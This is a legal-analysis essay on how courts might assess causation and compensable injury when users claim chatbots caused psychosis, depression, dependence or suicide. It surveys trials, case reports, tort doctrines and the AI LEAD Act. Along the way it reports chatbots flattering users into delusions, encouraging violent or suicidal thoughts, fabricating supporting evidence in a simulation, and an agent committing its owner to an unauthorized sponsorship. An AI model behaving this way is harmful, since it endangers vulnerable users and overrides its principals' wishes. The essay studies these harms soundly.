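Some of Wolf River Electric's former customers could say that they had canceled their contracts because they had read a false claim about the company in Google's results. A person who has developed psychosis or depression cannot identify the cause that way, because he does not know what would have happened without the chatbot. His lawyers need evidence of general causation, meaning that talking to a chatbot can cause this kind of illness, and of specific causation, meaning that it caused his. Smoking is known to cause lung cancer, but a smoker who also spent thirty years in a uranium mine may struggle to prove that smoking caused his.

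### Screening the experts

Jurors cannot settle general causation from their own experience, so each side hires experts, and the judge decides beforehand whether the jury may hear them. The federal test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The US Supreme Court told judges to admit scientific testimony only if it is relevant to the case and its reasoning is reliable. Judges may consider whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether the field accepts it. Since 2023 the federal rule has stated explicitly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony probably meets the standard. California judges, who will screen the experts in the grouped ChatGPT cases,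 exclude opinions that rest on speculation or on studies that do not support them.

When a judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on general causation, the case is usually over, and a whole group of cases may end too. Arnold & Porter predicts that suits over AI may survive early motions and then depend on expert evidence and each plaintiff's individual proof. This matches what happened to the Bendectin families, whose case went back to a federal appeals court. The court rejected their expert evidence in 1995, largely because it did not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

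### The doubling rule

The appeals court relied on the following arithmetic. Suppose that in one year 10 of every 1,000 people who do not use a companion app become depressed, compared with 15 of every 1,000 users. The relative risk, or RR, is 15 divided by 10, which is 1.5. If the app accounts for the whole difference, 10 of the 15 depressed users would have become depressed anyway and five would not. The chance that the app caused any one of the 15 cases is therefore one third. In general, the chance that the exposure caused a given case is (RR − 1)/RR.

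| Relative risk | Cases per 1,000 users | Cases due to the app | Chance that the app caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

A plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, so a relative risk is enough on its own only if it is above 2.

The best population figures on AI and depression are far below that. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. Of those who used AI at least daily, 32.0% had moderate or worse symptoms of depression, against 25.9% of the rest, a relative risk of about 1.24. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the chance that it caused a particular daily user's depression would be only 19%. The link was strongest at ages 45 to 64, with an odds ratio of 1.54. An odds ratio overstates relative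 risk when a condition is this common, but even treating it as the relative risk gives a chance of only 35%. Perlis and colleagues add that depressed people turning to AI would explain their results equally well.

Texas's highest court adopted the doubling rule in 1997 for plaintiffs who rely on population studies. New Jersey's highest court had declined to treat it as a fixed requirement in 1992, when it revived a widow's claim that asbestos had caused her husband's colon cancer. The relative risk was only about 1.5, but the court reasoned that a jury could also consider that he had no other known risk factors.

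Epidemiologists, notably Sander Greenland, object that the formula misses cases that an exposure brings forward. Suppose an app causes psychosis at 25 in people who would otherwise have developed it at 30. A study that counts cases up to age 40 would find the same rate among users and nonusers. The formula would then put the chance that the app caused a user's psychosis at zero, although each affected user lost five years of health.

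An average can also hide a vulnerable minority. If all users start with the same risk, and an app triples it for one user in ten and does nothing to the others, the relative risk for the whole group is 1.2. The formula then gives every plaintiff a 17% chance that the app caused their illness, when the right figure is 67% for the vulnerable users and zero for the rest. The rule also makes damages jump at a relative risk of 2. A company pays nobody at 1.9, although it caused 47% of its users' cases, but pays all of them at 2.1, although 48% would have become ill anyway.

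Evidence about an individual plaintiff can change the probability that the app caused his depression. Suppose that, among the 15 depressed users, six of the ten who would have become depressed anyway had a depressed parent or a drinking problem. A plaintiff with neither belongs to a group of nine, the five whom the app harmed and the other four, so the probability rises from 33% to 56%. This works only if the app harms people without such a history. If it mainly harms people who are already at risk, a clean history counts against him. Judges also want proof of general causation before they accept this reasoning, since ruling out a drinking problem does not show that an app can cause depression.

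### Trials of chatbot use

Randomized trials are the best way to find out what would have happened otherwise, because chance decides who gets which treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 981 adults by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on a subject of their choice.

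By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less with other people. There was no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants randomly assigned to personal conversations ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who talked for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose marriage fails in the second week may talk more and feel lonelier because of it. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user about 28, so the trial provides little evidence about a plaintiff who talked for five hours a day.

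The trial may help plaintiffs more as evidence of what OpenAI knew. Four of its researchers co-wrote the paper, which reported the link between heavy use and dependence in March 2025, a month before the period covered by the first eight complaints against the company.

In November 2026 a second trial supplied the comparison that the first lacked. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to let software block more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly the difference between 50th and 46th place among 100 people ranked by loneliness. They also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked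 ChatGPT. Two weeks after the block ended they were still less lonely, though only 442 of the 625 answered that survey. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

The trial is good evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. However, participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up ChatGPT may have expected to feel better. People who could not bear two weeks without a chatbot were also unlikely to sign up, so the trial probably left out those most like the dependent woman in the opening example. The effect was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but it did not vary with hours of daily use, which makes it harder for a lawyer to argue that heavier use does more harm.

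Chatbots can also help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students given Flourish, an app designed to support well-being, reported more positive emotion than a comparison group. A company could cite this result to show that talking to software is not harmful in itself, while a plaintiff could cite it as a sign that a safer design was possible.

No trial is likely to test whether chatbots cause psychosis. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a group of 981 people would be expected to include fewer than one such user. Trying to cause psychosis in participants would also be unethical.

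### Surveys and company counts

Surveys reach more people and follow them for longer, but they cannot show whether chatbot use harmed people or whether people who were already struggling chose to use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. Why people use AI seems to matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between how often they used AI and depression after adjusting for other factors. Students who used it for company had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to look things up had fewer. A survey of general AI use is therefore poor evidence in court about a companion app.

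OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which includes its estimate of psychosis and mania, also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) multiplies these rates by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI then reported, which gives roughly 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with possible suicidal plans.

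OpenAI warns that its software for detecting such rare conversations produces false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged seven of every 10,000 healthy users, it would report a rate of 0.07% even if no user was ill. The larger problem for a plaintiff is that people who don't use chatbots also become psychotic. OpenAI did not count them, so its figures can't be used to calculate relative risk. The figures are much better evidence that the company knew some of its users were in danger.

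### Clinical records and case reports

Doctors' notes describe people who are certainly ill. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients at one American medical center whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Of these, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients who had used chatbots without harm. This suggests that people in the early stage of a psychotic illness are especially vulnerable. But 25 of the 28 had already taken psychiatric medication, so few of them had been entirely well. Most of the records date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing is consistent with harm from that model's flattery, but equally consistent with more people using chatbots.

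Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, describes 38 patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, most often by worsening their delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes the lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, as calling these cases the tip of the iceberg, because a search finds only what a doctor wrote down. Such notes have become more common, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. Some patients also used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms. The researchers do not claim to have proved that chatbots caused the harm.

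Case reports differ on the chatbot's role. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. His doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, so the chatbot cannot have started his illness, though it may have slowed his recovery. In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

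An expert for a plaintiff with psychosis would therefore have little to cite. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, only seven of them on psychosis, and describes that research as largely conceptual. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. A strict judge could exclude the expert for that reason, although the Supreme Court remarked in 2011, in a case about a nasal cold remedy, that doctors and courts sometimes infer causation without statistically significant data. The plaintiff would have a stronger claim that a chatbot worsened an illness than that it started one, because most of the recorded cases involve worsening.

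### A simulated conversation

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether this could lead even a perfectly logical person into a false belief.

Their simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and she adjusts her belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if that means making something up. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted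 how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when one in ten of the chatbot's replies flattered her, and in half of the conversations when all of them did. A chatbot that made things up at random misled her less often, because its errors did not follow her opinions. Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot that reported only true facts could still mislead her by choosing which ones to mention, and she remained vulnerable even when she knew the chatbot might be flattering her.

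In the simulation, sycophancy is a but-for cause of the delusion, because the researchers changed nothing else. An expert could use the simulation to explain how flattery might produce a delusion, but not to prove that it did so in a real person. Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, nobody should be surprised when humans are. This argument is strongest for people who have stopped talking to others, because the simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, while real users usually have friends or family who can tell them they are wrong.

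The finding about informed users weakens the defense that a warning protected the user. It also weakens a failure-to-warn claim, because the plaintiff has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury.

### Transcripts and reruns

A chatbot case may have a complete transcript with the time of every message, whereas a drug case has no comparable record of what happened inside the patient. If the man in the opening example first mentioned his mission on March 3, and the chatbot agreed on March 4, the jury can see who raised the idea. If he was still typing at 4 a.m. every day from March 10, the jury can see when he began losing sleep. The transcript may also help show whether he became ill before he started using the chatbot heavily.

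A few alarming screenshots are a poor substitute for the full conversation log. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger usually builds over days or weeks, and that a user can withdraw from other people and lose sleep even though no single message is unsafe. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the log as the main evidence for dividing responsibility and look for the point where the software departed from what the user had authorized. Yao is mostly concerned with AI agents that carry out tasks, such as one that committed its owner to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs when he had wanted a speaking slot. The method is harder to apply to companionship, because a lonely user has not given the chatbot a task to depart from.

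*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports signs of delusional thinking in every user's log, often encouraged by the chatbot. In a third of the cases where someone confided thoughts of violence, the chatbot's reply was encouraging. But the researchers had chosen people who had suffered delusions. To learn whether encouragement causes delusions, they would also need logs from people who received as much encouragement and stayed well.

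A plaintiff can also ask an expert to give the man's messages to the model he used and to a less flattering version, and compare the replies. A model's answers vary, so the expert would need to repeat this many times and report how often each version's replies affirmed that he had a mission. This would suit the *Daubert* test well, because other experts could repeat it and measure its error rate. The plaintiff would need the company to preserve the old model, its hidden instructions, and any information stored about the man.

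Companies already compare the safety of their models. OpenAI had clinicians review its models' answers to difficult mental health conversations. They found 39% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In an automated test, the updated model's answers met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August 2025. These results are strong evidence that OpenAI could make a safer model. California courts allow evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases, but not to prove negligence.

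A rerun becomes less reliable as it goes on. If the safer model had questioned the mission on March 4, the man would have written something different on March 5, and nobody knows what. The expert can fairly compare single replies, but to continue the conversation he would have to invent the man's side of it or have another model simulate him. The transcript shows what the man read and wrote, and the rerun shows what a different design would probably have answered, but neither can show whether he would have stayed well with the safer model.

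### Earlier illness

Companies will often be able to show that the plaintiff was already unwell. Among the 185 accounts of harm that Morrin and colleagues studied, 32% mentioned an earlier mental illness. This does not excuse the company by itself. Mr. Justice Kennedy explained in *Dulieu v White* that a careless person cannot complain that the victim had an unusually thin skull. The defendant must pay for the whole injury, even if a sturdier person would have suffered a smaller one.

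The thin-skull rule helps a plaintiff only once he has proved that the defendant injured him. If he would have had the same breakdown in the same month anyway, his fragility is the cause. But if the chatbot set off an illness that might never have appeared, he recovers damages for the whole illness. In Canada he must also pass the test of ordinary fortitude, which defeated the claim of a man who found a fly in his drinking water.

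Companies will also argue that the illness caused the chatbot use. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults, found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of using AI for mental health support than other people. Surveys like that of Perlis and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of harm. The argument is weaker against the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which assigned people to stop at random. An individual plaintiff can answer it with school reports, medical notes or payroll records from before the first conversation. Illness can also lead to chatbot use that makes the illness worse, and in that case the company's argument explains only why the person started.

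### The user's own fault

Arnold & Porter suggests that companies may also blame users for misusing a chatbot or getting around its safeguards. California would reduce the award by the user's share of the fault. Most states award nothing once that share reaches 50% or 51%, and Maryland and a few others award nothing if the user was at fault at all.

*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, examined those that might distort a user's view of reality. It reports that the most common mechanism was flattering agreement, not invented facts, and that users most often sought out the distortion and built on it. A company could therefore blame the user. A plaintiff could reply that the maker of a product has to plan for how people actually behave, and that someone who has lost touch with reality cannot be expected to notice the flattery. Many courts consider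 a mentally ill plaintiff's own capacities when deciding whether he took reasonable care. Some also refuse to count a patient's self-harm against him when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

Jurors may want to blame the software, which is not a legal person and cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping call, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

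In the first round, 36% of the participants blamed the AI in at least one story. When they had to reassign the AI's share of the blame, they seldom gave all of it to the company. In 73% of these verdicts, some of it went to the victim or the user, though much of this was rescaling, in which everybody's share grew in proportion. By a stricter measure that accounts for rescaling, the victim or the user still took on extra blame in 27% of them.

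None of the stories involved psychological harm, and in each of them the victim and the user were different people. In most chatbot cases they are the same person, so any blame shifted to the user reduces the victim's award. Suppose a jury assigns 45% of the fault for a $100,000 injury to a depressed user, 40% to the company and 15% to the chatbot. If the chatbot's share is added to the company's, the user receives $55,000. If the jurors instead divide it between the user and the company in proportion to their shares, the user's share rises to 53%. She then receives $47,000 in California and nothing in a state that bars recovery for plaintiffs more than 50% at fault.

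Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about such limits and showed them what each verdict would pay. Only 10 of 258 verdicts then moved across a limit, compared with three of 131 in a group not told about the limits, so a plaintiff cannot count on jurors to protect her award. The researchers propose letting victims collect the full award from any careless company or user, but they concede that this does not help when jurors shift the blame to the victim. California's AB 316, which Yao discusses, gives plaintiffs some protection because a company can no longer defend itself merely by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. A judge could also tell jurors to treat the software's conduct as the company's.

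### Suicide as an intervening act

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, so someone whose carelessness preceded it was not liable for the death. They have made several exceptions, including for defendants who caused a mental illness that left the victim unable to control his actions, and for hospitals, jails and others who have taken charge of a person they know to be at risk. In 1960, a California court added an exception for people who intentionally cause serious distress that is a substantial factor in the death.

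The families suing OpenAI can argue that the chatbot caused or deepened the illness, but they need the same medical proof as a survivor would. OpenAI can point to a 1988 decision in which California's highest court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. That comparison fits a chatbot that merely failed to suggest a helpline, but not one that encouraged a user to harm himself. If the chatbot did encourage him, the families can also argue that OpenAI is still liable for what he then did, because an intervening act does not usually excuse a defendant when the risk of that act is what made the conduct careless.

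In England, the House of Lords reached a similar result in 2008. A machine had severely injured Thomas Corr at a car factory, and he became depressed and died by suicide almost six years later. The court held his employer liable for the death because depression from the accident had impaired his capacity to make a reasoned choice.

### The same illness under three tests

The man in the opening example would fare differently depending on which test of causation a court applied. Suppose he has proved that the chatbot was defective because it endorsed delusions, and that he became psychotic while using it. The table shows his position under each test for three different facts that might come out at trial. The but-for column applies that test without exceptions, although many courts that use it make an exception for double causes.

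| What the evidence shows | But-for cause | California's substantial factor | European presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly as likely as not that he would have become ill anyway | He loses | He loses | He wins, if psychosis is typical of the defect |
| The chatbot and a drug he was taking would each have been enough alone | He loses | He wins | National law decides |
| He would have become ill a year later without the chatbot | He recovers for the lost year | He recovers for the lost year | He recovers for the lost year, in an amount that national law sets |

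The European rule matters most in the first row. The company has to disprove the link, so it bears the loss when the evidence is evenly balanced. The presumption also makes up for the higher standard of proof that some European claimants face. A German judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, not merely think it more likely than not, so without the presumption the man would have a harder task in Munich than in San Francisco. He would still have to persuade the court that psychosis is typical of a flattering chatbot, and the court would hear about the same 28 American and 38 Danish patients on that question.

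The presumption does not help the woman who depends on her chatbot, because the directive does not cover unhappiness that no doctor has recognized. In California, she would have better evidence of general causation than the man, because a randomized trial links chatbot use to loneliness and no such trial links it to psychosis. But the effect in the trial was too small to prove on its own that the app had made her as lonely as she is.

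## Which injury and fault thresholds fit conversational AI

A claimant who proves that a chatbot harmed her can still lose, because courts compensate only some kinds of harm and only when it results from certain kinds of fault. Three hypothetical cases show how much the outcome depends on which test a court applies.

Aaron pays $20 a month for a general-purpose chatbot. Over several months he comes to believe he has a secret mission. A psychiatrist diagnoses psychosis, and he spends three weeks in a hospital before he recovers. Beth uses a free companion app for a year. She drops her friends, sleeps badly and feels miserable whenever she is offline, but she never sees a doctor. Carla's 15-year-old son dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that she knew nothing about, and she reads the transcripts a week later.

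The table assumes that each of them can prove that the company was careless, that its chatbot was defective, and that the chatbot caused the harm. It also assumes that nobody at the company saw the conversations. For Carla, it covers only her own distress, not any wrongful-death claim.

| Test | Aaron | Beth | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional infliction (US) | Probably loses, because no person treated him outrageously | Loses for the same reason | Loses, because she was not present |
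| Negligence with physical symptoms (some US states) | Probably meets the test | Probably fails, because poor sleep is too slight | Loses, because she did not see the death |
| Undertaking or relationship rule (US) | Doubtful for a general-purpose product | Uncertain, but her best American claim | Probably loses, because the company dealt with her son |
| Recognized psychiatric illness (England) | Meets the test | Loses | Loses even with a diagnosis, because she saw no accident |
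| Serious and prolonged disturbance (Canada) | Meets the test | Can meet it if others describe how she changed | Meets it, but probably loses because she was not there |
| Loss of money (many US consumer laws) | Can reclaim his subscription if the company misled him | Loses | Loses |
| EU product liability | Wins | Loses | National law decides |
| EU data protection | Wins only if unlawful use of his data caused the harm | The same | Probably loses, because the data were her son's |

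The results do not follow the amount of suffering. Carla has probably suffered most and does worst, while Aaron, who has recovered, does best.

### Tests designed for accidents

The impact rule and the zone-of-danger rule don't work for chatbots, because text on a screen doesn't strike the user or put them near an accident. A court that applied either rule literally would reject Aaron's claim along with that of someone a chatbot had annoyed for an afternoon. Judges created these rules to separate genuine claims from false ones, which the rules can't do if they exclude everyone.

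A few users might still pass. A user who survived after a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself could say, as Beth could not, that it had put him in immediate danger.

The requirement of presence at the scene is harder to dismiss, because it also limits how many relatives can sue. Carla was not there when her son died, but she may learn more about what happened to him from the transcripts than a mother at the roadside learns from hearing a car brake. If reading a record counted as presence, the number of claims would still be small as long as courts still required a close family tie. The better argument against her is Lord Oliver's, that people must bear grief as an ordinary part of life. That argument has force against a claim for grief alone, but less if the company's conduct kept her from helping her son.

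Some parents describe a loss of that kind. *ChatGPT will see you now*, an article in the plaintiffs' lawyers' magazine *Advocate*, quotes the mother of a young woman called Sophie, who died after discussing suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. The family does not blame ChatGPT for her death, but her mother thinks it "helped her build a black box" that hid how distressed she was. No existing test treats a lost chance to help as an injury.

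Carla's best argument would rest on a promise the company had made to her. Suppose she had turned on parental controls that were supposed to alert her to signs of danger, and no alert came. The company would have undertaken a task for her as well as for her son, much as a telegraph company undertook to deliver news of a death. Australia's High Court accepted a similar argument from the parents of James Annetts, whose employer had assured them that he would be supervised.

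### Tests that can be transferred

Canada's requirement of a serious and prolonged disturbance works for chatbots because it concerns how badly a person has suffered, whatever the cause. Beth would have to show that her year of misery went beyond ordinary unhappiness. Her messages could help, because she wrote them before she had any reason to exaggerate for a lawsuit. But people play roles with companion apps, and a user who types that she cannot live without her companion may be acting out a romance. A court would need other evidence, such as Beth's work records or testimony from the friends she dropped.

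Requiring a diagnosis also works for some claims, and it works well for Aaron's. Beth's claim, however, would depend on when medical committees recognize her condition. The World Health Organization's list of diseases has included gaming disorder since 2022, but it has no entry for dependence on a chatbot. If the organization added one, a user with Beth's symptoms might have a claim in England that Beth does not have today. Even then, a diagnosis might not be enough, because a company can argue that an addict chose to use its product. Knox and colleagues note that gamblers rarely win when they sue casinos for creating or exploiting an addiction.

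The relationship rule is the most promising American test, because companies sell companion apps as emotional relationships. *AI Companions and Family Law*, a draft by the Columbia law professor Clare Huntington, describes an app that limits free users to friendship and charges for a romantic relationship. It also mentions a user-created chatbot called "Psychologist" that had received more than 95 million messages. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, Huntington says that users may feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot, but "are in a relationship with a tech company." A company that charges for romance has taken on responsibility for its customers' feelings at least as clearly as an undertaker has.

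The rule is difficult to use for three reasons. First, the judge in *Garcia* found no special relationship under Florida law. Courts elsewhere could find one, as the District of Columbia's did for Terry Hedgepeth.

General-purpose chatbots are another difficulty because many people use them as friends, though products like Aaron's are not sold that way. A court could look at what the company built as well as how it advertised. If the company gave its product a memory, a personality and an affectionate manner, and its own figures showed that users were becoming attached, calling it a productivity tool should not be enough to avoid the rule. Without those facts, Aaron's claim would be weak, and he would do better to rely on product liability.

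The rule might also give companies a reason to withdraw products that some people value. Figueroa (2026) reports that a group of women suffered psychological distress when a popular "boyfriend app" abruptly closed. If selling companionship creates a duty to avoid causing serious distress, that duty could reasonably include giving some notice before closing the service, but it could not sensibly require a company to run an unprofitable app forever.

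### Company knowledge as a substitute for intent

Intentional infliction of emotional distress fits conversational AI poorly, because the test of outrage concerns how one person chose to treat another. The supervisor who mocked William Harris knew about his stutter and looked at him while imitating it. Nobody at a chatbot company treats Aaron that way. Yao calls looking for intention inside the software a dead end, because researchers cannot yet read a neural network's internal states well enough to meet a court's standards of evidence.

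A plaintiff can instead try to rely on what the company knew. It might have known that its product harms some people, that the product has a particular defect, or that a specific user was in danger.

Substantial certainty that an act will cause harm can count as intent, but the comments to the Third Restatement of Torts limit this to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small group in one area. Without that limit, every builder of a skyscraper would intentionally injure workers, because construction firms can predict that someone will fall. Likewise, a chatbot company with 100 million users does not intend their breakdowns merely because it can predict the number quite accurately.

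The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991). Relatives of about 16,500 dead people alleged that funeral businesses had secretly removed and sold organs and mixed up the ashes. The businesses must have known that the families would be horrified if they found out. The court still rejected the claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct was not directed at the relatives and did not take place in their presence. It let close relatives sue for negligence if they had known that the businesses were providing the services, even though they had not seen the mistreatment. Since the court rejected intentional infliction claims over conduct this extreme, a chatbot company is unlikely to be liable on that ground.

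Recklessness is easier to prove, and a known failure rate helps to prove it. Suppose the company with 100 million users learns that its flattering model causes a severe breakdown in one user in 100,000 each year, or 1,000 people, and that a less flattering version would spare half of them. If the change costs $10 million, the company would spend $20,000 for each breakdown prevented, and refusing looks like indifference. If it costs $5 billion, or $10 million for each breakdown prevented, refusing may be reasonable. The plaintiff would have to show that the company knew the rate at which its product caused harm. OpenAI's published estimate of psychosis and mania among its users does not give that rate, because it does not show how many of them the product made ill.

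For some claims, it can be enough that a company knew of a defect, even if it knew nothing about the victim. The judge in *Garcia* allowed Megan Garcia's claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies to proceed, partly because internal Google reports had allegedly described the dangers of the model behind the app. She reasoned that these allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. In the same order, she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, so alleged knowledge of the danger was not enough to make the conduct outrageous.

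A company's knowledge about a particular user is the closest substitute for intent. In a suit that The Volokh Conspiracy describes, a woman alleges that a ChatGPT user harassed and threatened her, that OpenAI failed to intervene, and that she suffered panic attacks and lived in constant fear. Her claims include negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. That claim depends on what OpenAI knew about this user, not about users in general.

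Often, however, only another program will have detected the danger. If software flags Aaron's account and no employee looks at the flag, it is debatable whether the company knows about the danger. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston let a jury add together what several bank employees knew, but in that case a person held each piece of knowledge. It seems fairer to treat an unread flag like a letter the company received but didn't open, because a company that assigns nobody to review its flags should not be better off than one that reviews them badly.

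This reasoning may discourage companies from measuring harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies heavily on them to do so. If counting breakdowns can make a company legally reckless rather than careless, its lawyers may advise it not to count. OpenAI published its estimates voluntarily, and plaintiffs' lawyers will quote them. Negligence law weakens the incentive not to count by holding companies responsible for what they should have known, but it does not remove that incentive, since a missing study is still less damaging in court than an alarming one. A rule requiring companies to measure such harms would work better.

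Ramakrishnan suggests judging the model's behavior instead of the company's state of mind. When that behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, he would have courts extend the duty of care to emotional injury and let the plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The proposal would preserve what is useful in the outrage test, because jurors could read the transcript and decide whether a person who wrote those words would have committed a serious wrong. A chatbot that urged Carla's son to kill himself would clearly qualify, although extending the duty to his mother would be a further step. Aaron's case is less certain, because a person who sincerely shares somebody's delusion may be foolish rather than wicked. The proposal would not help Beth, because her companion was kind, flattering and always available, and a friend who behaved that way would have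 done nothing wrong.

### Injuries that no test catches

Some harms would fail every test in the table. One is mild harm to a great many people, such as the slight loneliness linked to ChatGPT in the trial of giving up AI assistants. If ordinary use makes ten million people lonelier, and each would value that harm at $5, the total is $50 million. But nobody will hire a lawyer over $5, and no court would call the individual injury serious.

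Dependence is harder to treat as an injury when the user welcomes it. Knox and colleagues distinguish between giving people what they want now and serving their wishes about what they want, and compare the first to handing a cigarette to a smoker who hopes to quit. But some users don't want to stop. Figueroa mentions a man who spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend, which his wife later discovered. He may have thought the money well spent, and although his wife may feel betrayed, most American states have abolished the tort that let people sue their spouse's lover for alienation of affections.

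Victims of manipulation can also be content. Krook finds that definitions of manipulation in medicine, politics and law all involve influencing another person's choice through deception or trickery. Suppose Beth's companion steadily turned her against a political candidate by inventing stories about him, and she voted accordingly. She has lost no money, feels no distress and may never find out. The newer state laws on companion chatbots would not help her. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), the California and New York laws focus on expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and leave out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually.

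There is a good case for leaving most of these injuries uncompensated. Companion apps help some people. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and other research in which voice assistants helped autistic teenagers manage their daily routines. A company that had to pay every user who became sadder, but received nothing from those who became happier, might remove the features that helped people or program its chatbot to end any conversation about grief.

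Fairness supports the same conclusion. People have no claim against a charming friend who takes up too much of their time, or against a partner who leaves them. An adult who knows that her companion is software and enjoys its company has made a choice that courts usually respect. Knox and colleagues themselves count a person as harmed only if she is worse off overall than she would have been without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one, and many contented users would not meet that definition.

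The comparison with friends is weaker than it looks because a company, unlike a friend, can test different ways of saying goodbye on a million people to find which one keeps them talking longest, and it profits from the result. That is a strong reason to regulate such design, but not necessarily to compensate everyone exposed to it. For mild harm and welcome dependence, the restrained view seems right, because a lawsuit would cost more than the injury. But it seems wrong for Beth, because a year of serious distress is a substantial injury whether or not a doctor has diagnosed it. The Canadian test shows that courts can recognize such an injury without compensating everyone who has been briefly upset.

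### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Its definition of harm covers "mental or psychological anguish, emotional distress, or distortion of a person's behavior" and does not require a diagnosis, physical symptoms or a minimum duration. Aaron, Beth and Carla could all meet it. Carla could also rely on a clause that includes losses "deriving from" another person's death or injury, whether or not she was present.

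The clause on distorted behavior might even cover manipulation that caused no distress. But it ends with the words "that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person", borrowed from the privacy torts, and judges would have to decide whether these words also limit claims for distress. They probably apply only to distorted behavior, since "offensive" describes conduct better than a feeling. On that reading, a user could sue over a single afternoon of distress, a claim that a Canadian court would dismiss.

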